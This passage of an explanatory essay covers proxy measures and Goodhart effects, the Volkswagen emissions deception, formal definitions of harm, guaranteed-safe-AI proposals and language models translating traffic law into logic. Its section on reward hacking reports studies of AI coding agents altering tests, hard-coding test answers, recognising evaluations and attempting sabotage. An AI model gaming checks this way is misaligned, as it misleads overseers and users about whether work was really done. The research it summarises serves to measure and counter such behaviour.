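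Causal effects occur when someone changes the measure without changing what it stands for. Suppose factories with few accident reports are usually safer than factories with many. A manager who doubles the length of the report form will get fewer reports but the same number of accidents.

Adversarial effects occur only when a second party has different aims and knows what the measure is. The traditional example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras.

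*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of this list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that the regressional effect doesn't resemble what Goodhart described. The second objection has some merit, because noise alone makes the chosen design worse than its score suggests, but not worse than the other designs. That gap can still be large enough to matter for safety.

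### How much of a good score is luck

Let *G* be a design's true safety compared with the average design, and *X* the error in measuring it. The measured safety is

*M* = *G* + *X*

Assume that *G* and *X* are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same variance. Someone who sees only a score of *m* can't tell how much of it is safety and how much is error. Since the two have identical distributions, each contributes half on average, so the expected true safety is *m*/2. The design is only half as good as it looks. The general formula, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, apply to AI training, is

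expected *G* = *m* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*X*))

For example, suppose a company tests 100 brake designs and measures how many metres shorter than average each design's stopping distance is. If the true differences and the measurement errors both have a standard deviation of one metre, the best score will be about 3.5 metres, but the design that gets it will truly be about 1.8 metres better than average. If the requirement is 3 metres, that design passes, though the chance that it truly meets the requirement is about 4%.

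Even when designs are equally good, measurement errors can make one look best. Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this effect in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, which the online entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are each worth zero, and the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of one. The option with the highest estimate looks 0.85 better than it is, on average.

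With normal errors, the highest score is still the best choice, and a buyer who knows the variances can halve it to correct for the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that choosing ever higher scores can make the true result worse when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible. For example, a simulator might usually be wrong by a few centimetres but contain one bug that gives a perfect score to a car that drives through walls. A search through a million designs may well find that car and rank it first.

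El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that when errors are heavy-tailed, keeping fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive, even if the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.99. An algorithm that keeps only the best of a million candidates is far more selective than that.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American law limits how much nitrogen oxide a car may emit. Regulators checked the limit in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a set pattern of speeds. In effect, the check was

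always ( laboratory-test implies emissions-within-limit )

Volkswagen sold cars with software that kept emissions within legal limits during official tests but not in normal driving. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes a notice of violation from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which says the software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure to detect when the car was being tested. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, cars with the 2-litre engine emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, and those with the 3-litre engine up to nine times. The case covered about 590,000 American vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016.

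Volkswagen's deception came to light after the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the emissions of a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5 on the road. The results didn't match those from the laboratory. EPA and its Californian counterpart, CARB, investigated. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* records that the company admitted the deception in September 2015, after the two agencies demanded an explanation. Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies.

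The law already banned "defeat devices", which bypass or disable a required part of the emission controls. But the laboratory test measured exhaust, whereas enforcing the ban meant looking for hidden software. The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reported that EPA wrote to all manufacturers on 25 September 2015, a week after the notice, to say it was adding evaluations designed to find such devices. *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015), from the trade association NACS, adds that the agency would no longer rely only on laboratory tests.

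### AI models that pass the test without doing the task

A learning algorithm can produce a result similar to Volkswagen's deliberate deception without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If some answers score well without doing the task, training makes those more likely too, which researchers call reward hacking.

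*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a training run on programming tasks in which the model could influence the check on its own work. After training with no countermeasure, 49.8% of its responses combined a wrong solution with a check that could not fail. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports a comparison of two related models from DeepSeek. The model with extra reinforcement learning exploited loopholes in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the model without it. This difference is suggestive, but it comes from only one family of models.

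Scores from a learned judge can become unreliable more gradually. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing against a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which answers people prefer. The reward model's scores kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined.

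It is usually hard to tell whether a finished model has passed a test honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solved this by altering the tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written specification. The models were told to follow the specification, so any pass meant the model had violated it. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks in large code bases, but only 2.9% of a similar set of small, self-contained problems. Some models altered the tests, and others wrote code that handled the tested inputs as special cases.

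*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on tasks that were possible. The agents had to build 30 systems, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel, and could see tests of each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the same features, as real users would. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but many did far worse on the hidden ones. In the worst run on the largest tasks, the gap between visible and hidden scores was 100 percentage points. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

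Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking. That is probably too broad, because a program whose features don't work together may just be badly built, and weaker models had larger gaps. But a customer who sees only the visible tests would find poor construction as hard to spot as reward hacking.

Vague tasks seem to make the problem worse. In *EvilGenie* (2025), three commercial coding agents wrote the expected test answers directly into their programs on at most 2.1% of clearly stated problems, but on 22% to 44% of problems where the tests rejected some reasonable readings of the instructions. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about nine of these ambiguous problems, so the higher rates are rough.

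Newer models cheat somewhat less on impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking* summarizes the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026. It gives a cheating rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, against 45% for the earlier Opus 4.6. When the models were told not to cheat, the rates were 20% and 37.5%, respectively. Researchers designed these tasks to tempt the models, so the figures are not rates for everyday work. *EvalSafetyGap* also warns against pooling rates from different studies.

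Models that learn to exploit their training checks may also misbehave in other situations. *RH-Detect* (2026) cites research by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which such models also cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage.

### Countermeasures

Zhong and colleagues measured several remedies. The table shows how often GPT-5 passed impossible tasks whose tests contradicted each other.

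| Change | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| stricter instructions | small problems | 92% | 1% |
| stricter instructions | large code bases | 66% | 54% |
| option to stop and call for a human | large code bases | 54% | 9% |
| tests hidden from the model | large code bases | 54% | near zero |

Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply but the least reliable. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found reward hacking in 57.1% of judgments. A warning about valid methods lowered that rate by only about six percentage points. Letting the model call for a human helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1 than with GPT-5.

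Withholding the measure works better, but hiding the tests also made the models worse at ordinary, solvable tasks, since programmers also learn from failed tests. A withheld measure also becomes less reliable when it is reused to choose between designs. If the brake company retests only its winning design, the new score will average 1.8 metres instead of 3.5, because the new errors did not affect the choice. If it retests all hundred designs and picks the best again, luck will again affect the winning score.

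Random inspection avoids giving a system a fixed test to be tuned to. If a car breaks a limit on one journey in a hundred, checking 300 randomly chosen journeys gives a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Volkswagen's software weakened the emissions controls in all normal driving, so a few road tests were enough to expose it. But an inspection has to look like ordinary use. Snorkel AI's *Adapting Senior SWE-Bench for more benchmark-aware models* (2026) reports signs of reward hacking in under 1% of its initial trials. The company still tightened its restrictions after Claude Fable 5 proved better at recognising when it was being tested.

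Averaging several independent measures reduces the role of luck. With *k* measures whose errors are independent and as large as before, the expected true safety rises from half the score to *k*/(*k* + 1) of it, which is two-thirds for two measures and 90% for nine. Measures that share an error don't provide this benefit. Adding measures can also make it clear that nothing satisfies them all. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that raised its score for sorting items into groups by making the groups uselessly small. Its developers added a constraint and another measure, and in 15 runs the agent never met all three criteria for a usable result at once.

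Developers can also limit the optimisation itself. Gao and colleagues let a large reward model stand in for the truth and tuned language models against smaller imitations of it. The true score rose at first and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the best imitation score, the true score followed the curve

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* is a statistical distance from the original model's behaviour, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at *d* = *α*/*β*, so the whole gain is lost at twice the best distance. Finding the peak requires some access to the true score, which in practice means expensive human judgement.

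The usual way to limit tuning is to penalise drift from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, this penalty did no better than stopping early. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that such a penalty can work well if the measure's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high score despite the penalty while being no more useful than before. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, but they think the independence assumption fails in practice.

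Two newer methods had better results in the papers that introduced them. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* reports a method that suppressed reward hacking and kept the gains in accuracy. Baldo and colleagues had a language model look for bad behavior during training and write new penalties for it, which allowed longer training before quality fell.

Field data are the hardest to game if the people who collect them have no stake in the result, as in West Virginia. But they arrive late. The first cars with Volkswagen's software were from model year 2009, and the EPA did not issue its notice until September 2015.

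## Can harm itself be defined formally?

The school-bus formula has loopholes because distance is only a proxy for the children's safety. A specification could instead require the car not to harm anyone. This requirement would leave a learning algorithm fewer loopholes, but a program can check it only if someone defines harm.

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) start from what they call the most widely accepted definition of harm: an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not taken it. The definition is counterfactual, meaning that it depends on what would have happened without the action. A surgeon who amputates a crushed leg to save a patient's life doesn't harm her in this sense, because she would have died without the operation.

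### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment A saves 60% of those who would have died and has no effect on anyone else. Treatment B kills a random 20% of patients and cures the rest.

| Out of 100 patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| recover, and would have recovered untreated | 50 | 40 |
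| recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

Both treatments leave 80 of 100 patients alive. But B kills the other 20 at random, so half of them would have recovered without it. B therefore harms 10% of patients, and A harms none.

To put this as a formula, let *U* be how well off a patient ends up and *U*₀ how well off she would have been under a baseline action, here no treatment. Then

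harm = average of max(0, *U*₀ − *U*)

benefit = average of max(0, *U* − *U*₀)

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, treatment A has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment B has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, the rise in survival from 50% to 80%. A program that maximises survival therefore ranks the two equally, though Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour A.

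They give a program the doctors' preference by subtracting *λ* × harm from each treatment's score, where *λ* is the extra weight on harm. Suppose an improved version of B kills only 15 in 100 patients, so it saves 85 and harms 7.5. With *λ* = 1 it scores 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775, and the program still chooses A, which scores 0.8, even though five more patients in every hundred die than under B. With *λ* = 0.5, the program chooses B. Somebody has to choose *λ*, because medical data can't determine it.

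Avoiding harm also differs from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant could remove all the risk by cancelling the investment and giving her back the $80. But she would often have received more than $80, so by the formula above, cancelling causes an average harm of about $51. If the assistant instead makes a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received, it does no harm, even though her return is just as uncertain as before.

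### What the calculation needs

No clinical trial could fill in the table directly, because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't. Trials of A and B would both show 50% survival without treatment and 80% with it. Those figures are consistent with any level of harm from 0 to 20%, since the 20% of patients who die after treatment might all have died without it or might all have recovered.

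Richens and colleagues use a structural causal model to fill the gap. It has variables for the action, the circumstances and the outcome, and an equation that determines each variable from its direct causes. It also has hidden factors, such as whether a patient's immune system can beat the disease alone, with a probability for each. To calculate harm, a program also needs the baseline action and a score for how good each outcome is for the person.

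If a patient dies after treatment B, her death shows that she was one of the 20% whom the drug kills, but not whether her immune system could have beaten the disease. The program keeps this information about her, changes the action to "no treatment" and recalculates. She then has a 50% chance of recovery, so the expected harm to her is half a life. A patient who dies after treatment A must have had an immune system that couldn't beat the disease, so the expected harm to him is zero.

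Richens and colleagues also describe how to calculate an upper limit on harm without knowing the full model. With only the trial figures, that limit is 20% for both drugs, so a cautious checker would treat the harmless drug and the harmful one alike. The researchers prove that algorithms that can't reason about counterfactuals will choose harmful policies after certain changes in conditions, so ignoring counterfactuals doesn't solve the problem.

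### Preemption and omission

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a case in which the simple definition gives the wrong answer. A military drone is near two camps, one of refugees and one of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. If it had not, the rebels would have killed them anyway. The refugees would have been no better off, so the bombing does not count as harm under the simple definition. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another can.

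Beckers and colleagues solve this problem with Halpern's definition of an actual cause. Doing *x* rather than *y* caused an outcome if both *x* and the outcome happened, and if doing *y* would have led to a different outcome while certain other facts stayed as they were. The definition also excludes irrelevant details from the cause. Here we hold fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody. If the drone holds its fire and the rebels still kill nobody, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths.

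They then define harm, in outline, by two conditions:

- the action, rather than some alternative, caused the outcome rather than a better one
- the outcome is worse for the person than a default level of well-being

This changes the count for treatment B. Ten of the people it kills would otherwise have died of the disease, but the disease didn't kill them. If we hold that fact fixed and take survival as the default, B harms all 20 people it kills. Richens and colleagues provide a separate measure for complicated cases like this, which accounts for the path from action to outcome.

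The causal definition also covers omissions. If a neighbour promises to water someone's plants and doesn't, his inaction can count as a cause of the plants' death, because watering would have saved them. But the same reasoning applies to every stranger who could have watered them. Whoever builds the model has to exclude the strangers, through the alternatives the model allows or the default it sets.

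### Better off than what?

Richens and colleagues compare an outcome with a default action, and Beckers and colleagues compare it with a default level of well-being. Either way, someone has to choose the baseline. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo when judging a medicine, and standard clinical practice when judging a doctor for negligence. The choice can reverse the result:

| Baseline | Harm from A | Harm from B |
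|---|---|---|
| no treatment | 0% | 10% |
| treatment A | 0% | 16% |
| treatment B | 16% | 0% |

If B is the standard treatment, each of the 20% of patients who die under A would have had an 80% chance of surviving under B, so A harms 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of patients. Switching a hospital from either drug to the other harms 16% of patients and benefits another 16%.

Beckers and colleagues describe a medical dispute of this kind. An AI system that reads brain scans is more accurate than doctors overall, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the system's result with what a human would have found. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy.

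Their example from driving is harder. A car on a motorway is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle, and its driver, Bob, may need ten seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Doing nothing would have injured him much more, so against that baseline the car did him good. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved round the obstacle unhurt. Whether he is right depends on the model's equation for his driving, and nobody can test his claim after the event.

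Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending her life can express their disagreement by choosing different defaults. That is a fair defence of the definition as a way to analyse arguments about harm. The flexibility is less helpful to a programmer, because the default has to be in the code before the car sets off, just as the braking rate in the RSS formula must be.

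### "But for" in court

Courts have long used a counterfactual test. To decide whether careless conduct caused an injury, they usually ask whether the injury would have happened "but for" that conduct. Beckers and colleagues point out that this test is the special case of their causal definition in which no other facts stay fixed.

In the English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1968), a hospital sent home a night watchman who had drunk tea containing arsenic, and he died. The court found the hospital negligent but not liable, because he would have died even with proper treatment.

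The but-for test also produces absurd results in some court cases. In *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway* (1927), two fires merged and burned the plaintiff's property, and either would have burned it alone. Under the test, no one would be liable for either fire. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the railway liable for its fire anyway. American courts make an exception for such cases, whereas Halpern's definition has a general rule, under which the two fires together are the cause and each is part of it.

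A civil court also has to reach a yes-or-no verdict, usually by deciding what is more likely than not. A patient killed by treatment B had exactly a 50% chance of recovering untreated. If long-term survival were the only issue and nothing more were known about each patient, none of the 20 families could prove that the drug more likely than not made the difference, although ten of the patients would have survived without it. A family that did prove causation would still have to show a lack of reasonable care, so a program that calculates harm does not determine legal liability.

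### Guaranteed safe AI

Halpern is also one of the 17 authors of a proposal to apply this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing can't provide enough confidence in a powerful AI system. They propose three components:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of what would happen as a result of the system's outputs
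- a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects in terms of that model
- a verifier, which produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification if the model is right

The evidence may be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The structure is the same as in Jackson's lift example, with the world model as the assumptions about the environment. But that example needed only a few assumptions about a sensor and a motor, while a system required not to harm anyone needs a model of every way it could harm someone.

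Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 and specifications from 0 to 7, by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is a level 1 world model, and a causal model that human experts have fully audited is level 3. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as the school-bus formula, are level 3 specifications. A specification that uses a neural network to identify buses is level 4. A level 7 specification would encode everything humans might want in every context.

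They also require a specification that the system can satisfy completely. A system rewarded for ever higher scores always has a reason to keep searching for them, but one that has met its specification can stop. This reduces the pressure that makes proxies fail, though the system could still find a loophole in the specification.

Human behaviour is probably too complex to model both accurately and intelligibly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model list a range of things people might do, and that the verifier check the specification against all of them. RSS already does this for one driver, whose car may brake at any rate up to a limit. A wider range makes the guarantee safer but can make it useless, as with the 727-metre following distance.

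They cite Beckers and colleagues for a possible formal definition of harm but accept that the word is vague. Whether a chatbot's advice causes harm may depend on many facts about the person who follows it. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice it *believes* to be harmful would avoid this problem, but checking that requirement would take a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs. They add that proxies can often replace "harm", but using proxies brings back the problem that a direct definition was meant to solve.

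### Is the proof the easy part?

The main objection to the proposal is that the model and the specification are harder to get right than the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions.

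Small errors in the model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

Suppose a controller acts ten times a second and the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step. The guarantee is then about 96% for an hour and 70% for ten hours, even though the proof itself contains no mistake.

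Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty, as in this formula, so that a poor model produces a weak guarantee rather than a false one. This works for uncertainty that somebody thought to include, but the designers of the Cruise taxi wouldn't have assigned a probability to dragging a pedestrian, because they hadn't considered it.

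They also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, this would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But a system could be dangerous with only one reliable way to do damage, whereas a safety proof needs a model that covers all the ways it could do damage. The information the system relies on might also be in a form that no human could audit.

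Their best reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so people can examine them. This is a good reason to build such models, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantees will be strong enough to rely on. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more optimistic, citing recent research in which systems learned world models with measurable errors. A verifier could allow for those errors, at least in conditions like the ones where they were measured.

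### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple led until 2026 at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original aim, a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. Nine teams began work on guarantees for such uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

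The plan then changed substantially. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities the programme had meant to develop would soon exist anyway. ARIA cancelled an £18 million machine-learning project and moved the money to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. In May 2026 the new director, Ammann, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in which she adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

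By December 2026, the programme had produced foundational work but no gatekeeper. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on the mathematics of a common language for models, specifications and proofs, and at least seven of their projects have closed. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that a team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its processes and is now developing tools with industrial partners. Eight new projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme ends in late 2027.

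ARIA said it chose cybersecurity for its urgency and the chance of quicker results. The model and the specification are also easier to write in this field. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann's letter in SoTA Letters, mentions a proof that a compression program always restores the original file exactly. That requirement needs no definition of harm and no model of anything outside the computer. Success with such software would be valuable, but it would be weak evidence that anyone can guarantee the safety of a power grid.

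Ammann accepts much of the critics' case. She writes that proofs are getting easier to produce, but that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". Her plan therefore includes tools to help people find hidden assumptions and awkward cases, and research on how the people affected should choose acceptable levels of risk.

The plan also keeps a counterfactual definition of harm. One of its example specifications is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. For a grid controller, this could be a very lenient baseline. If doing nothing would black out a whole region, a controller that needlessly cuts off one town while saving the rest leaves that town no worse off than the baseline, so the cut would not count as harm. It would count if the controller were compared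 with a competent human operator, but then somebody would have to define a competent operator.

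## Can language models do the translating?

People wrote nearly all the formulas described so far by hand, which was slow. The German motorway project needed three organisations to formalise 111 rules. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can draft a formula in seconds. According to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), such models are now the most common way to translate ordinary sentences into temporal logic. Older programs mostly required restricted English or matched each sentence to one of a fixed set of patterns.

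TR2MTL (2024), an early attempt to translate traffic law, used GPT-4 on rules from the StVO and the Vienna Convention. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) gives its accuracy as 72.91%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the figure is mainly useful as a starting point.

### From a sentence to a formula

Methods vary, but a careful one has five steps:

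1. The model lists the terms in the rule and matches them to existing predicates.
2. It drafts the formula.
3. An ordinary program checks that the formula is well formed and uses only known predicates. If not, the model tries again.
4. A program or a second model turns the formula back into English.
5. A person compares that English with the original rule.

The draft can be written in temporal logic, in a programming language such as Prolog, or as conditions for a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all of them. In *Supporting Formal Software Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues used solver conditions for nine Lockheed Martin systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet interpreted the engineering requirements, and an automatic verifier checked the software against the resulting conditions.

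The fourth step is most reliable when a fixed program does it. In *Mind the Gaps: Logical English, Prolog, and Multi-agent Systems for Autonomous Vehicles*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa wrote the Highway Code's junction rules in Logical English, a restricted English that software converts to Prolog and back. A language model is riskier because it may correct the rule while translating it. It has probably read many descriptions of school-bus laws, so it could turn a faulty formula into a correct English statement of the law, and the reviewer would approve the formula.

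### A solid white line in four stages

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, tested a single long prompt that leads a model from a traffic rule to Prolog. Their twenty rules come from German court decisions about the solid white line. Under the first rule, a driver on a road with such a line must not use the oncoming lane when overtaking. The model, GPT-4.1, handled it like this:

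1. It extracted the parts of the rule. The driver is the agent, overtaking is the action, using the oncoming lane is the method, and the rule is a prohibition without exceptions. It also listed unstated facts, for example that the line separates opposing traffic.
2. It described the scene in plain English, with a slower vehicle ahead and a driver who would have to cross the line to pass it.
3. It wrote the Prolog code. A Prolog program consists of facts and if-then rules.
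4. It set out all of this in a fixed format with a short explanation, so that a reviewer can trace each part of the code.

The resulting code prohibits the driver from overtaking if:

- both vehicles are in the same lane
- a solid white line separates that lane from the one next to it
- the next lane carries oncoming traffic
- the driver overtakes by using that lane

The human graders gave this translation their top mark, but it would still cause problems in a car. Prolog has no built-in way to express time. If the car's software keeps updating the facts, the first condition becomes false once the car has moved across, and the prohibition lapses while the car is facing oncoming traffic. The last condition concerns how the driver is carrying out the manoeuvre. The car's own planner has this information in advance, but an outside checker has to infer it from the car's movements.

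The model also got one of the unstated facts wrong when it inferred that a road with a solid white line has a lane in each direction. Other rules in the same set cover solid lines between lanes going the same way, and lines along the edge of the road, which drivers may sometimes cross. The mistake is harmless here only because the code separately requires the next lane to be an oncoming one.

People who graded the code by hand judged 15 of the 20 translations from the four-stage prompt correct. The same model got 12 right from a plain prompt with 19 worked examples, and 11 when the rules were in a loose form of Logical English. The four-stage prompt did only slightly better than the plain one, avoiding four of its mistakes and making one new one. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance three times in eight.

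All three methods failed on a rule against starting to overtake where the lane is too narrow to pass without crossing the line. They didn't connect the narrowness to the ban. The connection matters because a lane too narrow for passing a lorry may be wide enough for passing a bicycle. They also failed on a rule that a pedestrian crossing such a road may trust that no vehicle is coming from the left in the oncoming lane. This rule is about what someone may assume, which helps a court assign blame but doesn't fit easily into code built around obligations, prohibitions and permissions.

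### What an accuracy score measures

"Accuracy" can mean that the output parses, that it matches an expert's formula, or that it gives the right verdict on test cases. Producing output that parses is much easier than meeting the other two standards. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects several examples of this gap. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but the results they cite are other people's. In one benchmark, models wrote specifications of existing software that scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real code. In another, an agent got 89.5% of its formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

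Matching an expert's formula is a stricter test, and a program can often apply it, because two formulas that look different can be proved equivalent. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) used this test on standard sets of short instructions. Its system gets four drafts from two language models and converts each into an automaton that accepts or rejects a sequence of events. It then looks for short sequences that some drafts accept and others reject. For the school-bus rule, one might be "the lights stop flashing, the bus stays, the car moves off". A language model judges whether the original text allows each sequence, which is easier than writing a whole formula, and the drafting models then revise their formulas.

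The system matched the reference formula 96.4% and 100% of the time on two sets from which Saha and colleagues had removed ambiguous instructions. A single model given five examples averaged 93.4% and 97.4%. With the ambiguous instructions left in, the system's scores fell to 87.8% and 75.8%. One ambiguous instruction is to go first to one place, then to another and stay there. The reference formula lets a robot visit the second place beforehand, though Saha and colleagues think the word "first" rules this out. A rival system trained on examples from the same source did slightly better on one of the sets with ambiguous instructions, presumably because it had learned which readings the reference formulas used.

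Other studies use a language model as the judge. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) describes a protocol that counts a translation as correct if it exactly matches the reference or if a second model judges it equivalent. The researchers chose the judge that agreed best with people and excluded it from the systems under test. These are sensible precautions, but the score still depends on the judge's decisions.

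Traffic law usually has no reference formulas. Saha and colleagues tested their system on 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words, and on a standard set of robot instructions, which average 9. The four first drafts of each formula were equivalent to one another for 86.7% of the robot instructions but only 25% of the Virginia laws. After revision, the system settled on a formula for 107 of the laws, though one of these formulas was trivially true, meaning that no behaviour could violate it.

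For each of the other 106, the researchers generated one of the shortest sequences of events that broke the formula. Two researchers judged whether that sequence also broke the law, and a third decided when they disagreed. The formula passed in 89 cases, or 84%.

Saha and colleagues call this a necessary condition for a correct formula, but it is a fairly weak one, because it can catch a formula that forbids something lawful but not one that is too lenient. Suppose a model translates the school-bus rule as "a car near a flashing bus must stop at some point". Any sequence that breaks this formula shows a car that never stopped, which is also illegal, so the formula passes the test. Yet it would let a car stop for one second and then drive past the children.

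| Study | What the models translated | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues, unambiguous benchmarks | short instructions | a program compares the result with a reference formula | 96.4% and 100% |
| Saha and colleagues, Virginia | 106 driving laws | people judge one violation of each formula | 84% |
| Zin and colleagues | 20 rules from court decisions | people read the code | 75% |

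None of the studies in the table ran the translated traffic rules on a large set of drives that lawyers had labelled as lawful or unlawful. A carmaker would learn most from that test, but it would require paying lawyers to label the drives.

### Where the translations go wrong

Some errors concern scope, meaning which words a condition applies to and for how long. In one of the German rules, a lane is for traffic going straight ahead or turning left. With the plain prompt, the model changed "or" to "and", producing a requirement that no single car can satisfy. Zin and colleagues also found that rules such as "Stop until the light turns green" tended to lose the "until" and become fixed prohibitions.

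Language models handle stated exceptions better than priorities between rules. GPT-4.1 usually captured "unless" clauses, but it didn't consistently record which rule takes priority when two conflict. The translated rules may then both permit and forbid a driver to cross a line. Virginia's legal code often puts an exception in a different section from the rule, so Saha and colleagues had their system look up every section that a law mentions. The lookup can't find an exception such as necessity if it comes from court decisions and the section doesn't refer to it.

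Vague words can lead a translator to invent a threshold. GPT-4.1 often avoided this by writing a predicate called "safe distance" and leaving it undefined, which is faithful to the law but gives a car nothing to calculate. A formula that Saha and colleagues present as a success contains a less obvious invention. Virginia drivers must make way for emergency vehicles "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit", and the formula expresses this as "eventually", which by itself allows any delay up to the end of the recording.

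The undefined term "safe distance" also doesn't correspond to anything a sensor measures. Checking the predicates against an approved list helps only if somebody has confirmed that the car can measure everything on the list. For Virginia, Saha and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the list of 352 predicates from the text of the laws. This keeps the formulas consistent with one another, but it doesn't tie them to what any car can measure.

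People make many of the same mistakes, as the bankruptcy study showed, so a model's error rate matters mainly in comparison with theirs. No study here had lawyers and programmers translate the same traffic rules as a model and graded both the same way. A model can produce a thousand formulas in the time a team takes to write one, which leaves much more to review.

### Cheap proofs need specifications

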